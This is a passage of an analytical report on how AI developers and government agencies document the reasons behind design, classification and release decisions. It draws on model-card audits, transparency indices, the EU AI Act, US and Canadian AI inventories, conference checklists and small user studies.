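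"To avoid bias" is an aim, though a lenient rater might count it as a reason. The card doesn't explain why leaving out demographic data would achieve that aim. Names and postcodes can reveal much of the same information, and a company without demographic data will find it hard to check whether its model treats groups differently. A team that had weighed these problems would have had something specific to write. Readers can't tell from this card whether the team considered them and went ahead anyway, or never thought of them.

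Salesforce also published one of the best cards in the sample, for a text generator called CTRL. According to the card, outside organisations evaluated the model before release. The card also describes in detail what the company did to prevent misuse. The difference between the two cards suggests that a company's reputation for documentation is a poor guide to how well it documented any one decision.

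Statements like the one about demographic data were common. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024), in *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, searched 2,347 documents from GitHub and Hugging Face for words related to ethics. They removed irrelevant documents and repeated text, then analysed the remaining 265. Their percentages therefore describe developers who had written something about ethics, a small and probably conscientious minority.

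Among the documents that mentioned risks in a model's behaviour, about 75 percent did so only briefly. Another 18.5 percent gave examples, and 6.2 percent gave test results. About a third of the documents that advised users on reducing risks included something a user could act on, while the others gave advice such as taking "appropriate" measures. Only about 17 percent of the 265 documents described what the developers themselves had done about ethical risks while building the model, and most of those steps concerned data.

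Gao and colleagues also found the same passages about ethics in many different projects. One template sentence, beginning "Significant research has explored bias and fairness issues with language models", appeared in 21 documents. Another 21 cards had ethics headings followed only by a placeholder such as "More information needed". The repeated text lacks substance because developers used the same words for different models. Leaving a placeholder is arguably more honest, since readers can at least see that nobody has done the work.

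A few developers were more specific. In the card for its language model Dolly, Databricks warns that the training data probably reflect the interests of its employees, who do not represent the world's population. This tells readers whose judgement shaped the data but not why the company used its own staff, although cost and convenience are easy guesses. Only five of the 265 documents raised such a concern about how people had put the data together.

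### No trade-offs in ten model cards

Choosing a threshold or excluding data usually involves a trade-off. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) looked for explanations of such trade-offs. They compiled 43 ethical requirements from 26 guidelines, three documentation frameworks, three earlier audits and ten model cards, and recorded which sources contained each one. Five of the ten cards came from a group the earlier audits had praised, and the other five belonged to models that were popular on Hugging Face in early 2025.

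Several guidelines required an explanation of the trade-offs between competing design goals, such as accuracy and fairness, or usefulness and privacy. None of the ten cards met this requirement, including the card for CTRL, the only one that reported an audit. Together, the five praised cards covered 13 of the 43 requirements, and the five popular ones covered 11. Both groups concentrated on what the models could do and how well they performed.

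Ten cards are too few for a reliable percentage, but half came from a pool chosen for quality, so the complete absence of trade-offs is still informative. The template may be partly responsible. According to Puhlfürß and colleagues, Mitchell and colleagues did not ask developers to explain trade-offs in the original model card proposal, whereas FactSheets, a similar format from IBM, includes such explanations. Mitchell and colleagues did recommend explaining which error rates the developers prioritised, but the criticism holds for most other trade-offs.

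### A field for the rationale, mostly empty

Dataset cards on Hugging Face are a more direct test because their standard template includes a "Curation Rationale" field. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues examined this field in a random sample of 321 non-blank dataset cards. It was empty in about 60 percent of them and missing from another 14 percent. About 16 percent contained the kind of information the heading called for.

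About one in six documented datasets gave a rationale in the field meant for it, and fewer than three in ten datasets had any documentation. If the sample was typical, roughly one in twenty datasets on the site had a rationale in that field. Some creators may have given their reasons under another heading. The researchers checked only whether the text suited the heading, so an entry such as "we needed more data" could have counted.

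The same creators filled in 66 percent of the fields about the dataset's general description, but far fewer of the fields that an affected person would most want to read: 14 percent of those about the dataset's creation and 8 percent of those about matters to consider when using it, such as bias and social impact.

Carefully made documents contain far more. In *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025) chose ten model cards and ten datasheets from research that cited the original proposals, on the assumption that researchers who cited the proposals would follow them more closely. They read more than 1,200 sentences to see which would help an engineer specify what a system must do. On average, 83 percent of the sentences in the model cards and 88 percent in the datasheets were relevant. The main faults were repetition and an uneven level of detail.

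This suggests that the formats produce more than padding. But Peng and colleagues were looking for facts about use, performance and limits, so a sentence could count as relevant without giving any reason. Sometimes the fact makes the reason obvious. For example, the datasheet for CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, states that its creators excluded images containing protected health information. The reasons for some other exclusions are not obvious.

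### Reasoning in papers and working files

A developer could object that these audits should have looked in the documents that the cards link to. Bhat and colleagues told their raters not to follow links to papers or other material unless the card made clear what a reader would find there. In their sample, 45 of the 132 documents linked to an academic paper without summarising its main points. All ten cards in Puhlfürß and colleagues' sample referred readers to further documentation. Gao and colleagues found a card that, for ethical considerations, only directed readers to the model's paper.

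Bhat and colleagues' rule is reasonable for many of a model card's intended readers, who may not get through an academic paper or find the relevant page. It is too strict for judging accountability, because a regulator or a lawyer can read a paper, and a reason that appears there is on the record. The audits therefore show how rarely cards contain reasons, but they understate how often developers have published reasons somewhere.

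*Do Datasets Have Politics?* (Scheuerman et al., 2021) analysed what 114 publications introducing image datasets for computer vision emphasised and what they left out. It found that the researchers who created the datasets valued efficient collection over care for the people involved, and preferred datasets that claimed to cover everything to ones tied to a particular setting. They presented their data as impartial and paid little attention to how their own position, or that of the people who labelled the images, might have shaped it. They also treated work on models as more important than work on data.

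These omissions matter because someone had to decide which categories to sort people into and who would apply the labels. If a paper presents the result as a neutral picture of the world, there seems to be no decision to justify. So a reader who follows the link from a card to a paper will often find more technical detail but not the missing reasons.

Analysts' working files are another possible source. Many data analysts work in computational notebooks, which combine code, results and written notes in one file, so they could easily write down a reason next to the step it explains. Rule, Tabard and Hollan (2018), in *Exploration and Explanation in Computational Notebooks*, studied more than a million notebooks on GitHub and found that a quarter contained no explanatory text. They then read about 200 notebooks that accompanied academic work. The great majority described methods, but only a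 minority discussed reasoning or results.

That study is eight years old, and it covered only notebooks that people had chosen to publish. Companies may keep better records in private design documents, messages and minutes of review meetings, but audits of public documents can't show whether they do. Still, the analysts were writing the notebooks partly for themselves, and they also recorded what they did much more often than why, so the pattern isn't limited to documents written for outsiders.

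### What the largest AI companies disclose

The cards on Hugging Face come mostly from small teams and individuals. Large AI companies publish much longer system cards, along with policies, technical reports and blog posts, so an audit of a single document would miss a lot. The Foundation Model Transparency Index avoids this problem by scoring the company. Researchers from Stanford and several other universities assess what each developer has made public about its main model, using 100 indicators, and give a point for each one on which the company discloses enough.

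The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models scored, which were current in 2025 and include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5.

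The average fell partly because the test changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators harder to satisfy and assessed four companies for the first time, two of which tied for the lowest score. But companies also cooperated less. Of those contacted, 74 percent agreed to submit a report about themselves in 2024, compared with 30 percent in 2025. Some companies also stopped disclosing some information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not.

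The index measures disclosure, and very few of its indicators involve reasons. Two cover why a company generated artificial training data and why it processed its data in a certain way. A company could presumably satisfy the second by explaining that it filtered web pages to remove offensive text, without adding that the filter also removed harmless writing by some groups or that the company had considered a less strict filter.

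Another indicator covers whether a company has matched its safeguards to the risks they are meant to reduce. Wan and colleagues point out that without this information, outsiders can hardly tell why a company adopted a safeguard. Eight of the 13 companies listed their safeguards, and five matched them to risks. Matching gives a reason for each safeguard a company adopted, but doesn't explain why it rejected others.

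The indicator closest to a launch decision concerns risk thresholds, the levels at which a company considers a risk low enough for normal use, high enough to need extra checks, or so high that it might not release the model. Seven companies had published theirs. A threshold published in advance can work like the written expectations that Enni and Assent recommend, because readers can later compare it with what the company did. For that, they also need the results of the company's risk tests. Only four companies had both tested for risks before release and published the results at release.

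No indicator covers why a company launched a particular model when it did, or what objections anyone raised. Earlier editions of the index covered how developers make release decisions. The nearest items in the 2025 edition are the thresholds, the stages of a release and an assessment of the model's benefits. Google's disclosure about stages is an example of what can earn a point. In it, Google writes that it "may start with testing internally", then move to trusted outside testers and a small share of users. This is a commitment to caution, but it would apply equally well to any Google model.

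A more recent audit, Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), also concentrates on disclosure. It tracks how well 13 organisations publicly document the effects of their models after release. The non-profit warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly have companies share information privately. That is a loss for the public, but it may not be one for accountability in Bovens's sense, since a regulator who receives a company's reasons in private can still question them and impose a penalty.

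### What release records can contain

When engineers release a new version of software, their delivery platform may also automatically log who approved the release and when. These logs are made at the time of the release and aren't written to impress readers, so they could help an investigator check a later explanation.

In a preprint from August 2026, Azarang surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms, 20 for general software and 27 for running AI models and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence). Thirteen of the 20 general platforms recorded by default who approved a release and when, compared with eight of the 27 AI platforms. Some recorded who had requested a release but not who approved it. One kept only the name of the last person to make a change, who might not be the person who authorised the release.

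A few of these records have space for a reason. Google Cloud Build's approval record includes the approver's account, the time, the decision and a comment, and GitHub's also includes a comment. Azarang graded what the platforms can record, not what people enter, so a comment might be a careful explanation, "looks good" or blank.

The survey also covered whether a record identifies exactly what the approver approved. An AI system's behaviour depends on the model, its instructions, the tools it can use and its settings, each of which can change separately. The safest record would include a digital fingerprint calculated from all of them, which would no longer match if anything changed. None of the 47 platforms recorded one by default. Sixteen of the AI platforms instead gave the combination a version number, but that number can stay the same when a component changes. On one platform, Vercel,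 a team can switch which model answers users without making a new release, so an approver's recorded reason may stay attached to a system the approver never saw.

This is one researcher's work, based on what the platforms' makers have written about them. Azarang graded everything twice, the second time without seeing the first grades. The two rounds agreed on 78 of 108 grades for the AI platforms and 43 of 47 for the fingerprints. In all four disputed fingerprint grades, the second round was stricter. The details will soon be out of date. For instance, OpenAI had scheduled the end of its versioning service for 30 November 2026, leaving customers to keep those records themselves.

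### Cards by people who did not make the decisions

An audit can show that a reason is present and, if the raters read closely, as Gao and colleagues did, give some idea of whether it is specific. It can't test fidelity, because the raters have no second source to check the reason against, and more questions or a larger sample wouldn't give them one. The invented lender's false sentence and its true one would both pass every audit described here.

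The audits include examples of text whose writers knew little or nothing about the original reasons. Bhat and colleagues found at least four cards that Hugging Face staff had written on behalf of a model's creators. Liang and colleagues found 639 cards with a section on environmental impact, and software had generated about 85 percent of those sections from a template. For the transparency index, the researchers used public information to write the initial reports for six of the 13 companies themselves.

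Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards attract users. A Hugging Face employee wrote new cards for 42 popular models that had a very short card or none, and downloads of those models rose moderately. Each card took about 40 minutes to write and averaged nearly 600 words, three times the length of a typical card on the site. An auditor counting sections would have ranked these cards well above most cards written by models' own developers, even though the employee had presumably made few of the decisions the new cards described.

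## When a law or a form demands a reason, and what people write

The developers in those audits could usually leave out a reason without penalty, but some laws and forms require one. The EU requires companies to explain their design choices to regulators, US federal agencies have to justify some of the labels they give their AI systems, and AI conferences make researchers explain their checklist answers. More people write something when they have to, but whether the reason they give is specific to the case depends a good deal on how the form works and who reads it.

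### What the EU's AI Act requires companies to explain

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI. Many of its strictest rules concern high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people for credit. The provider of such a system, usually the company that developed it, must prepare a technical file. *Annex IV* of the Act lists what the file must contain, including "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". Those assumptions include ones about the people on whom customers will use the system. The file must also describe what the system optimises for, and any trade-offs the provider made in meeting the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity.

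This demand is broader than anything in a model card, where nearly all the requests for reasons concern testing. The invented lender would probably have to explain its 15 percent threshold. But the provider decides which of its choices are "key", and the annex doesn't expressly require it to name the options it rejected or the people who decided. The clause on trade-offs arguably doesn't cover the lender's trade-off, because it came from the funder's cap on defaults, which is not a requirement of the Act.

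Other items in the annex call only for description. A provider has to explain how it obtained, selected and cleaned its data, but not why it left some out. The people responsible must also date and sign test reports, so an investigator would know when the tests took place and whom to ask about them. No item covers the reasons for launching the system.

The Act also leaves providers free to choose how they measure performance, and *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) shows how much that choice can affect the result. Yorke used eight set-ups of the same AI model to sort 1,200 parliamentary questions to British prime ministers into 21 topics, and compared the results with labels that people had assigned. The set-ups were all between 68.2 and 70.3 percent accurate, yet 24.3 percent of the questions received different topics depending on the set-up. When Yorke excluded those questions, the accuracy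 of the main set-up rose from 69.6 to 79.0 percent, although no label had changed. A provider could truthfully report either figure, and its file could explain why it measured accuracy without explaining why it excluded the disputed questions, which is the choice that raised the figure.

### Reasons for releasing a general-purpose model

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Their providers must also keep a technical file, and *Annex XI* repeats the wording on key design choices, rationale and assumptions. The annex has no clause on trade-offs, and the amount of information required may vary with the model's size and risk.

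Providers can use an official code of practice to show that they comply. The code's transparency chapter, which the European Commission (2025) published in July, covers this file and the information that providers give to companies building on their models. A separate chapter on safety and security applies to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which in practice means the most capable ones. A company that signs up to this chapter must send the EU's AI Office a report before putting such a model on the market. In the report, the company must justify why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, describe how it decided to go ahead, and state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

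None of the voluntary templates contains such a direct request for the reasons behind a launch. The last item is especially useful because, like the written expectations that Enni and Assent recommend, it gives a regulator something to check later. If one of those conditions arises and the company keeps selling the model, the regulator can ask it to explain that decision.

### Who may read the EU files, and when the duties begin

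According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the provider of a general-purpose model must hand over its technical file only when the AI Office or a national authority asks, and the authorities must keep it confidential. Companies that build on the model receive separate information about its capabilities and limits. The public gets a summary of the content used for training. Providers of free, open-source models don't have to prepare the file unless the model poses systemic risk.

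A regulator who can demand the file, question the company and penalise it is much closer to Bovens's idea of a forum than the readers of a model card are. Researchers have counted how many model cards contain a specific reason, but outsiders can't do the same for these files because they are confidential.

The rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, as a timeline from the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL shows. Models that were on the market before then must comply by 2 August 2027, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

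Providers of high-risk systems have longer. Their duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment to the Act postponed them, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Most providers, including those of recruitment and credit software, now have until 2 December 2027, and providers of AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate have until 2 August 2028. The recruitment and credit rules will not cover a system released before the 2027 date unless someone substantially modifies it afterwards. A company that releases a recruitment tool in November 2027 and never modifies it may therefore never have to write down its rationale. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. Smaller companies, including a new category with fewer than 750 employees, may use simplified templates for the file.

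A provider can also avoid the file by concluding that its system isn't high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 6* allows this even in a listed field such as recruitment, if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people. The provider makes the assessment itself, but has to document it before the system goes on the market and show the documentation to the authorities if they ask.

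The provider must register the exempted system too. The Commission proposed dropping this duty, but the EU's Council and Parliament both reinstated it, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. The final amendment kept the duty but shortened the registration. A journalist may therefore be able to learn that a company has claimed the exemption, but not to read its reasons.

### How US agencies label their AI systems

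US federal agencies publish an inventory of the AI they use. Each entry contains an agency's answers to a questionnaire about one use of AI. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, compared the releases for 2023, 2024 and 2025, during which the inventory grew from 710 entries to 3,611. Entries have no permanent identifier, so the researchers matched them by name and description and checked the doubtful pairs by hand. They found 1,332 uses that appeared in both 2024 and 2025.

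In 2024, agencies labelled each use as affecting people's rights, their safety, both or neither. In 2025, the government merged rights and safety into one "high-impact" category, with a definition based on the same kinds of effects. An agency's choice of category determines which questions it has to answer:

| Category in 2025 | When it applies | What the agency must explain |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact | The output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to important services | For systems in use: testing, potential impacts, monitoring, staff training and appeals |
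| Presumed high-impact, but not high-impact | The use looks like a high-impact one, but the agency judges that it does not meet the definition | Why it does not meet the definition |
| Not high-impact | All other uses | None of the above |

Of the matched uses, 272 had affected rights or safety in 2024. Agencies classed 228 of them as high-impact in 2025 and moved 16 to the middle category, where they had to justify the change. They moved the other 28 straight to "not high-impact" and gave no reason for 18 of them, which the rules allowed. The form therefore required no explanation for the largest possible change, from the category with the most questions to the one with the fewest.

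Some of the 18 moves may have been correct. The government had issued new guidance between the two releases, and an agency might also have read the definition more carefully or changed how it used the system. But readers of the inventory can't tell whether the system, the rule or only the agency's opinion had changed.

### Four kinds of generic answer

Requiring agencies to fill in the justification field worked almost every time. In 2025, 109 of the 110 uses in the middle category had a justification. By comparison, only about 16 percent of the dataset cards that Lang Oreamuno and colleagues sampled had suitable text under "Curation Rationale", which nobody enforced.

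It was less effective at getting substantive reasons. The 109 justifications contained only 69 different texts, and Das and colleagues found that these texts rarely addressed the particular use. They describe four common approaches to justification.

Some agencies repeated the definition. The Department of Justice gave the same sentence for all 32 of its entries, saying that the system's output was not a "principal basis for decisions or actions" with a significant effect on anyone. One entry was for LexisNexis Accurint, which the department had classed as affecting rights in 2024, though it described the system's outputs in the same words in both years. In 2024 it had also left the question about an impact assessment blank, and the question no longer applied once the system moved to the middle category.

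Other justifications relied on the people who use the output. The Department of Homeland Security wrote that the results of one system "can only be utilized for investigative leads" and that they could not determine any enforcement action. It did not explain how analysts weigh a match. Its answer is still better than the Justice Department's, because it describes a limit that someone could check. But a lead can have serious consequences for a person long before any formal decision.

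Another group described the use narrowly. Customs and Border Protection justified its classification of face matching at airline check-in by calling it "an option for travelers, not a requirement". This reason is specific, and quite a good one if travellers can refuse without any disadvantage, but the quoted words don't show whether they can.

Finally, some agencies put off the decision. Several Department of Energy entries read "In development stage and impact has not been determined". This may accurately describe an unfinished project, but it is a reason to leave the category open rather than to rule out a high impact.

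High-impact uses had similar gaps. Agencies left the question about potential impacts blank for 102 (44.9 percent) of the high-impact systems already in use, and 94 of those blanks came from the Department of Veterans Affairs. For a tool that screens job applicants' CVs, Homeland Security wrote that the impacts "will be identified during AI Impact Assessment", although staff were already using the tool.

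Whether an entry contained an answer often depended more on the department than on the system. The Justice Department left every required answer about the use of personal information blank in 2024 and none blank in 2025. Veterans Affairs answered for almost all its matched uses in 2024 and for none of the 159 in 2025. These sudden changes suggest that the departments changed how they filled in the form, since so many separate projects are unlikely to have changed at once.

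Das and colleagues studied only what agencies published, so the agencies may have fuller reasons in internal files. One researcher did the initial coding and refined it in discussion with three others, but they did not measure how often independent readers would agree. Other readers might therefore disagree about which answers are evasive, though anyone can count the blanks, the repeated sentences and the 18 unexplained moves.

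### A register that does not ask why

Canada's government published its first federal AI register in November 2025, covering 409 systems in 42 departments and agencies. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed every entry. The fields it lists cover what a system does, who developed it, who uses it, its data sources, its results and whether it involves personal information, but none is for the reasons behind a decision.

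The entries mostly present AI as a reliable tool. Das and colleagues found that 86 percent of the systems were for internal use, to make government work more efficient. The entries obscure how staff use their own judgement alongside a system, what training they need and how they deal with uncertain results. The researchers conclude that the register makes systems visible without giving people a way to contest them.

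These omissions are weaker evidence about the departments than the blanks in the US inventory, because nobody had asked the departments to explain their choices. They may have done so in Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessments, which a government directive has required since 2019 from agencies that deploy automated decision systems. These assessments consider the effects on people's rights and on fairness. The register may also improve, as the government plans a second version by the end of 2026.

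### Checklists at research conferences

Researchers who submit a paper to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, must include a completed checklist. Under the instructions, which appear in *From Training to Deployment* (2026), they answer "Yes", "No" or "N/A" to each question and add a justification of one or two sentences, even for "N/A". The organisers reject any paper without a checklist before review. Reviewers take the answers into account, and the conference publishes the final checklist with the paper.

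The standard for a good justification is lower. In an experiment at the 2024 conference, researchers gave authors an AI assistant that commented on their draft answers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) reproduces the assistant's instructions, under which a "Yes" need only point to the relevant section, while a "No" needs a proper justification. One example of an acceptable "No" is that the authors left out error bars because calculating them would take too much computing power. That is a real reason, but it would fit many papers. A more specific answer would state how much computing the extra runs would take and why the authors used their budget on something else, which is hard to fit in one or two sentences.

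Conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language, at first required authors only to tick boxes on a checklist. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed the checklists for 10,405 papers submitted to four conferences in 2020 and 2021. To submit a paper, authors had to mark whether it contained items such as a link to the code or an explanation of any excluded data, but they didn't have to include the items or explain why any were missing. The conferences showed the answers to reviewers and did not publish them.

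In 8.2 percent of the submissions, authors gave the same response to every item, usually "Yes". Papers with more "Yes" answers were generally more likely to be accepted, but those with only "Yes" answers were accepted less often than average. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some authors ticked everything just to get past the form. They think the lower acceptance rate shows that reviewers judged the papers and didn't rely on the checklist answers.

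Reviewers still found the form helpful, with about 60 percent of those asked calling it somewhat useful and 17 percent very useful. But the answers need checking. Magnusson and colleagues cite figures from NeurIPS 2019, where authors claimed to provide code for 38.8 percent of submissions, but the share fell to 27.7 percent when at least one reviewer had to confirm it. People's accounts of their own motives deserve at least as much caution, because they are harder to check than a link to code.

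### What changed when NLP authors had to explain a "No"

Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing the answers to make authors more accountable. The EMNLP conference did so in 2025, using the ACL Rolling Review checklist, which requires authors to explain any "No" answer. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, collected the checklists for all 3,214 papers accepted to the conference's two main tracks.

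In the more selective track, they examined 2,074 "No" answers that required an explanation. Authors left 213 of the explanations blank and wrote ten words or fewer in another 721. Jinnath and Zhao describe this 45 percent as poor or in bad faith, but they judged the explanations only by length, which isn't enough to support that description. "The dataset has no published licence" is specific in six words. They recommend a minimum word count, but a long answer can also be empty. The Justice Department's stock sentence is 32 words long and would have counted as adequate.

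The blank explanations are better evidence. Among authors who answered "No" to the question about their work's potential risks, 17.1 percent left the explanation blank, the highest rate for any question. The rate was 3.1 percent among those who answered "No" to the question about using AI assistants. The risk question is the most relevant to people outside the field, and answering it takes some thought.

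Even a "Yes" could be misleading. Authors had to point to the section that addressed the question, and some who claimed to have discussed risks pointed to a limitations section that covered only technical weaknesses. In 15.5 percent of the papers, the answers contradicted each other. For example, an author might say they used no datasets, models or similar material and then claim to have documented it. These contradictions look more like haste than deceit, since an author trying to deceive reviewers would probably have made the answers consistent.

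All these papers had been accepted, so neither a blank explanation nor a contradiction had prevented acceptance. According to Jinnath and Zhao, the authors appear to have known that the conference would publish their answers. Making the field compulsory and the answers public did not ensure careful explanations.

### When a demand for reasons works

The forms differ in when they require a reason, who reads it and how easily a person can avoid giving one:

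| Form | When it requires a reason | Who reads it | How to avoid giving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU file for high-risk systems | For key design choices | Authorities, in confidence | Assess the system as not high-risk, and document that assessment |
| EU file for general-purpose models | For key design choices | Authorities, in confidence | Release the model as open source, if it poses no systemic risk |
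| US inventory | For a use presumed high-impact that the agency judges is not | The public | Class the use as "not high-impact" |
| NeurIPS checklist | For every answer | Reviewers, then the public | No answer avoids it |
| ACL checklist at EMNLP 2025 | For a "No" | Reviewers, then the public | Answer "N/A" |

In the more selective EMNLP track, 30.9 percent of all answers were "N/A" and 11.3 percent were "No". Many of the "N/A" answers must have been right, since a paper without human participants has no consent to describe. But an author who isn't sure which answer applies can save some work by choosing "N/A". NeurIPS addresses this by requiring a justification for "N/A" as well.

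Officials face a similar temptation to reclassify a use of AI instead of answering questions about it. Federal agencies had until April 2026 to put safeguards in place for their high-impact uses. Das and colleagues, citing news coverage, report that after the deadline Veterans Affairs filled in the missing answers for most of these uses and moved the rest into categories that required none. The deadline seems to have produced real answers, along with some reclassifications that may or may not have been justified. To remove the incentive to reclassify, Das and colleagues recommend requiring an explanation whenever a use enters or leaves the high-impact category. It would give the old and new categories, the office responsible, the evidence that office considered, and whether the system, the criteria or only the record had changed. The Justice Department's stock sentence would not meet this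 requirement, because it contains no evidence about any particular system.

People probably also give better reasons when a reader can reject their answers, although the evidence for this is indirect. At the large technology company where Pushkarna and colleagues worked with 12 teams, reviewers of dataset cards got better explanations by asking follow-up questions, but at EMNLP, papers with blank explanations got through. EU regulators will be able to send back a vague rationale and penalise a company that refuses to improve it, but they have to ask for the file first.

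### Why a generic answer can still be useful

Critics can use a compulsory field even when people fill it with stock phrases. Das and colleagues could count the Justice Department's 32 identical sentences only because the department had to write something in each entry and publish it. A member of Congress or a journalist can now ask about Accurint by name. The Canadian register has no such field, so a critic can complain only that it is missing.

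Published answers also allow comparisons. Two parts of the Justice Department listed PATTERN, a tool that scores how likely prisoners are to reoffend. The Office of Justice Programs classed it as high-impact, and the Bureau of Prisons did not. Both may have had good grounds, since they may use the scores differently, but a prisoner's lawyer can now ask why the classifications differ.

An insincere reason can also bind the organisation that gives it. Homeland Security has said publicly that officials cannot base an enforcement action on the results of its investigative system. If someone can show that officials did so, the statement becomes evidence against the department, whatever its motive for writing it.

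Thirty-two similar systems might really share the feature that keeps them out of the high-impact category, so repeated text does not prove carelessness. A specific answer may be untrue, and nothing on these forms tests whether it was the actual reason. Readers can compare answers over time only if the old ones survive. In 2024, Homeland Security reported that people had an established process for contesting the results of its Hurricane Score, which staff use in managing individual cases. In 2025, it reported that the law ruled out an appeal. It did not explain the change, and someone who read only the 2025 entry would not know about the earlier answer.

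## Experiments on writing down reasons

Published documents can't show what their writers noticed, or what they considered but left out, so researchers have to watch people work to find out. Three small studies have done this with datasheets and model cards. They found effects on attention and writing, but they did not test fidelity, which requires knowing what actually influenced a decision. Older psychology experiments come closer to testing it, because the experimenters controlled what influenced people and could compare it with the reasons people gave.

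### What engineers noticed with a datasheet

In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) gave 23 people who worked with machine learning, about a third of them students, a project with several ethical problems. In the project, a chain of jewellery shops wanted software to detect faces in its shops, and later to recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour. Everyone received a description of the project and 171 photographs of faces, most of which appeared to show white men. Boyd also gave a datasheet to 11 participants, chosen at random. Participants had about 25 minutes to plan how they would use the photographs, thinking aloud as they worked. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with general questions about the plan and working up to a direct question about ethical or legal issues.

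| When the participant first mentioned an ethical issue | With a datasheet (11 people) | Without a datasheet (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The participant who never mentioned an issue was also the only one who had a datasheet and didn't open it.

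The difference is in the direction Boyd expected, but the groups were small. If the datasheet had made no difference, random assignment would still have produced a gap at least this large in its favour about 15 percent of the time. Boyd concluded that people with datasheets noticed issues at an earlier stage of the session. She didn't compare times in minutes, because the moment of noticing was often hard to identify. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when participants were probably already thinking about racial bias and policing.

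All 12 participants without a datasheet named an ethical issue by the end of the interview. Boyd also points out that they may have noticed just as much as those with one, but kept quiet because ethics seemed irrelevant to the task. If so, the datasheet mainly showed people that ethical questions were part of the job, which would still be useful in a workplace.

The recordings of what participants were reading are more convincing than the totals. Of the seven participants who raised an issue while working, four first did so while reading the datasheet. Another participant read the whole datasheet in order but jokingly dismissed much of it, repeatedly saying they didn't care, until they reached a question about whether anyone had analysed the dataset's impact on the people pictured. The answer was no, and the participant said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable".

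One of the most critical readers learned that the creators had deleted some images and said it would be nice to know why, because any deletion might introduce a bias. The datasheet template doesn't require that explanation. The same reader was somewhat reassured that a datasheet existed, taking it as a sign that people had already discussed concerns about the data, so readers can place some trust in a document before checking what is in it.

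Boyd's participants read a datasheet but didn't write one, so her results apply only to readers. She had also changed some of the facts in it, including the source of the photographs, which she gave as Photobucket instead of Flickr so that participants would not find the original dataset online. One participant sensibly reasoned that the faces would reflect the kinds of people who used Photobucket, then considered what biases the data might contain. The datasheet helped this person think about ethics even though it named the wrong source.

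### A prompt beside the code

Bhat and colleagues studied people as they wrote documentation. After auditing model cards, they built DocML, a tool that adds a panel to the notebook where a data scientist writes code. The panel lists the sections of a model card, with a short description of each and links to good examples. The tool also warns users about empty sections when they export the card and lets them link a section to the code it describes.

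The researchers recruited 16 people who had all shared at least one model, and gave the tool to eight, chosen at random. Everyone received a notebook and a poor model card that contradicted the notebook in three places. They had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and complete the card, then another 20 to build a new model and update the card to match.

Three of the eight people with the tool added something about ethics, and none of the other eight did. Because of a technical fault, one of the three got the tool only near the end of the second task, so the tool may not explain that person's addition. One of the three described the sensitive information the model used and how it might affect two groups of people. The other two recorded that the model used race and ethnicity. Readers would want to know that fact about the model, but it doesn't explain why anyone thought the model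 should use race.

The tool did not help people correct the card. Each group's eight copies of the card contained 24 contradictions in total, of which people with the tool fixed nine and people without it fixed ten. The tool had more effect on where people put their effort. Six of the eight who had it read the descriptions of the sections, particularly those on fairness and caveats, while the other group wrote mostly about how the model performed. Most people with the tool also kept the notebook and the card consistent when they made changes, which the others often failed to do.

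Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory is a poor place to test reminders, because they had just told both groups about model cards. The panel might make a bigger difference in an ordinary project, where nobody has mentioned model cards for months. People might also stop noticing it, as they do other on-screen warnings.

### What developers said and what they wrote

*Evaluating approaches for developers’ ethical reasoning and communication about Machine Learning models* (Nunes, 2021) compared what people said while completing a model card with what they wrote in it. Eight people with experience of machine learning imagined they were developing a model to assess either loan applications or university applicants. They talked to an interviewer as they filled in the card. Two researchers then labelled the passages about ethics in the transcripts and the cards.

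They found 119 such passages in the conversations and 31 in the cards. Some of that gap is unsurprising, since people say more than they write and a card is meant to be a summary. The kinds of remarks left out of the cards are more revealing. Participants described a development choice as unethical in 11 passages, all from the conversations, though three participants did use their cards to record choices they considered ethical. Only two of the 16 passages about consequences the participants wanted to avoid were in the cards.

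One participant, listing the information a loan model should use, said, "Then I can be a little unethical and ask for the address." The participant later warned in the model card that the model might use a link between address and income to refuse future applicants. A reader of the card would learn about the risk, but not that the participant had seen the problem and included the address anyway. Another participant said they had removed applicants' ages because using them was not fair. Their finished card still listed age among the variables and mentioned no problem with it.

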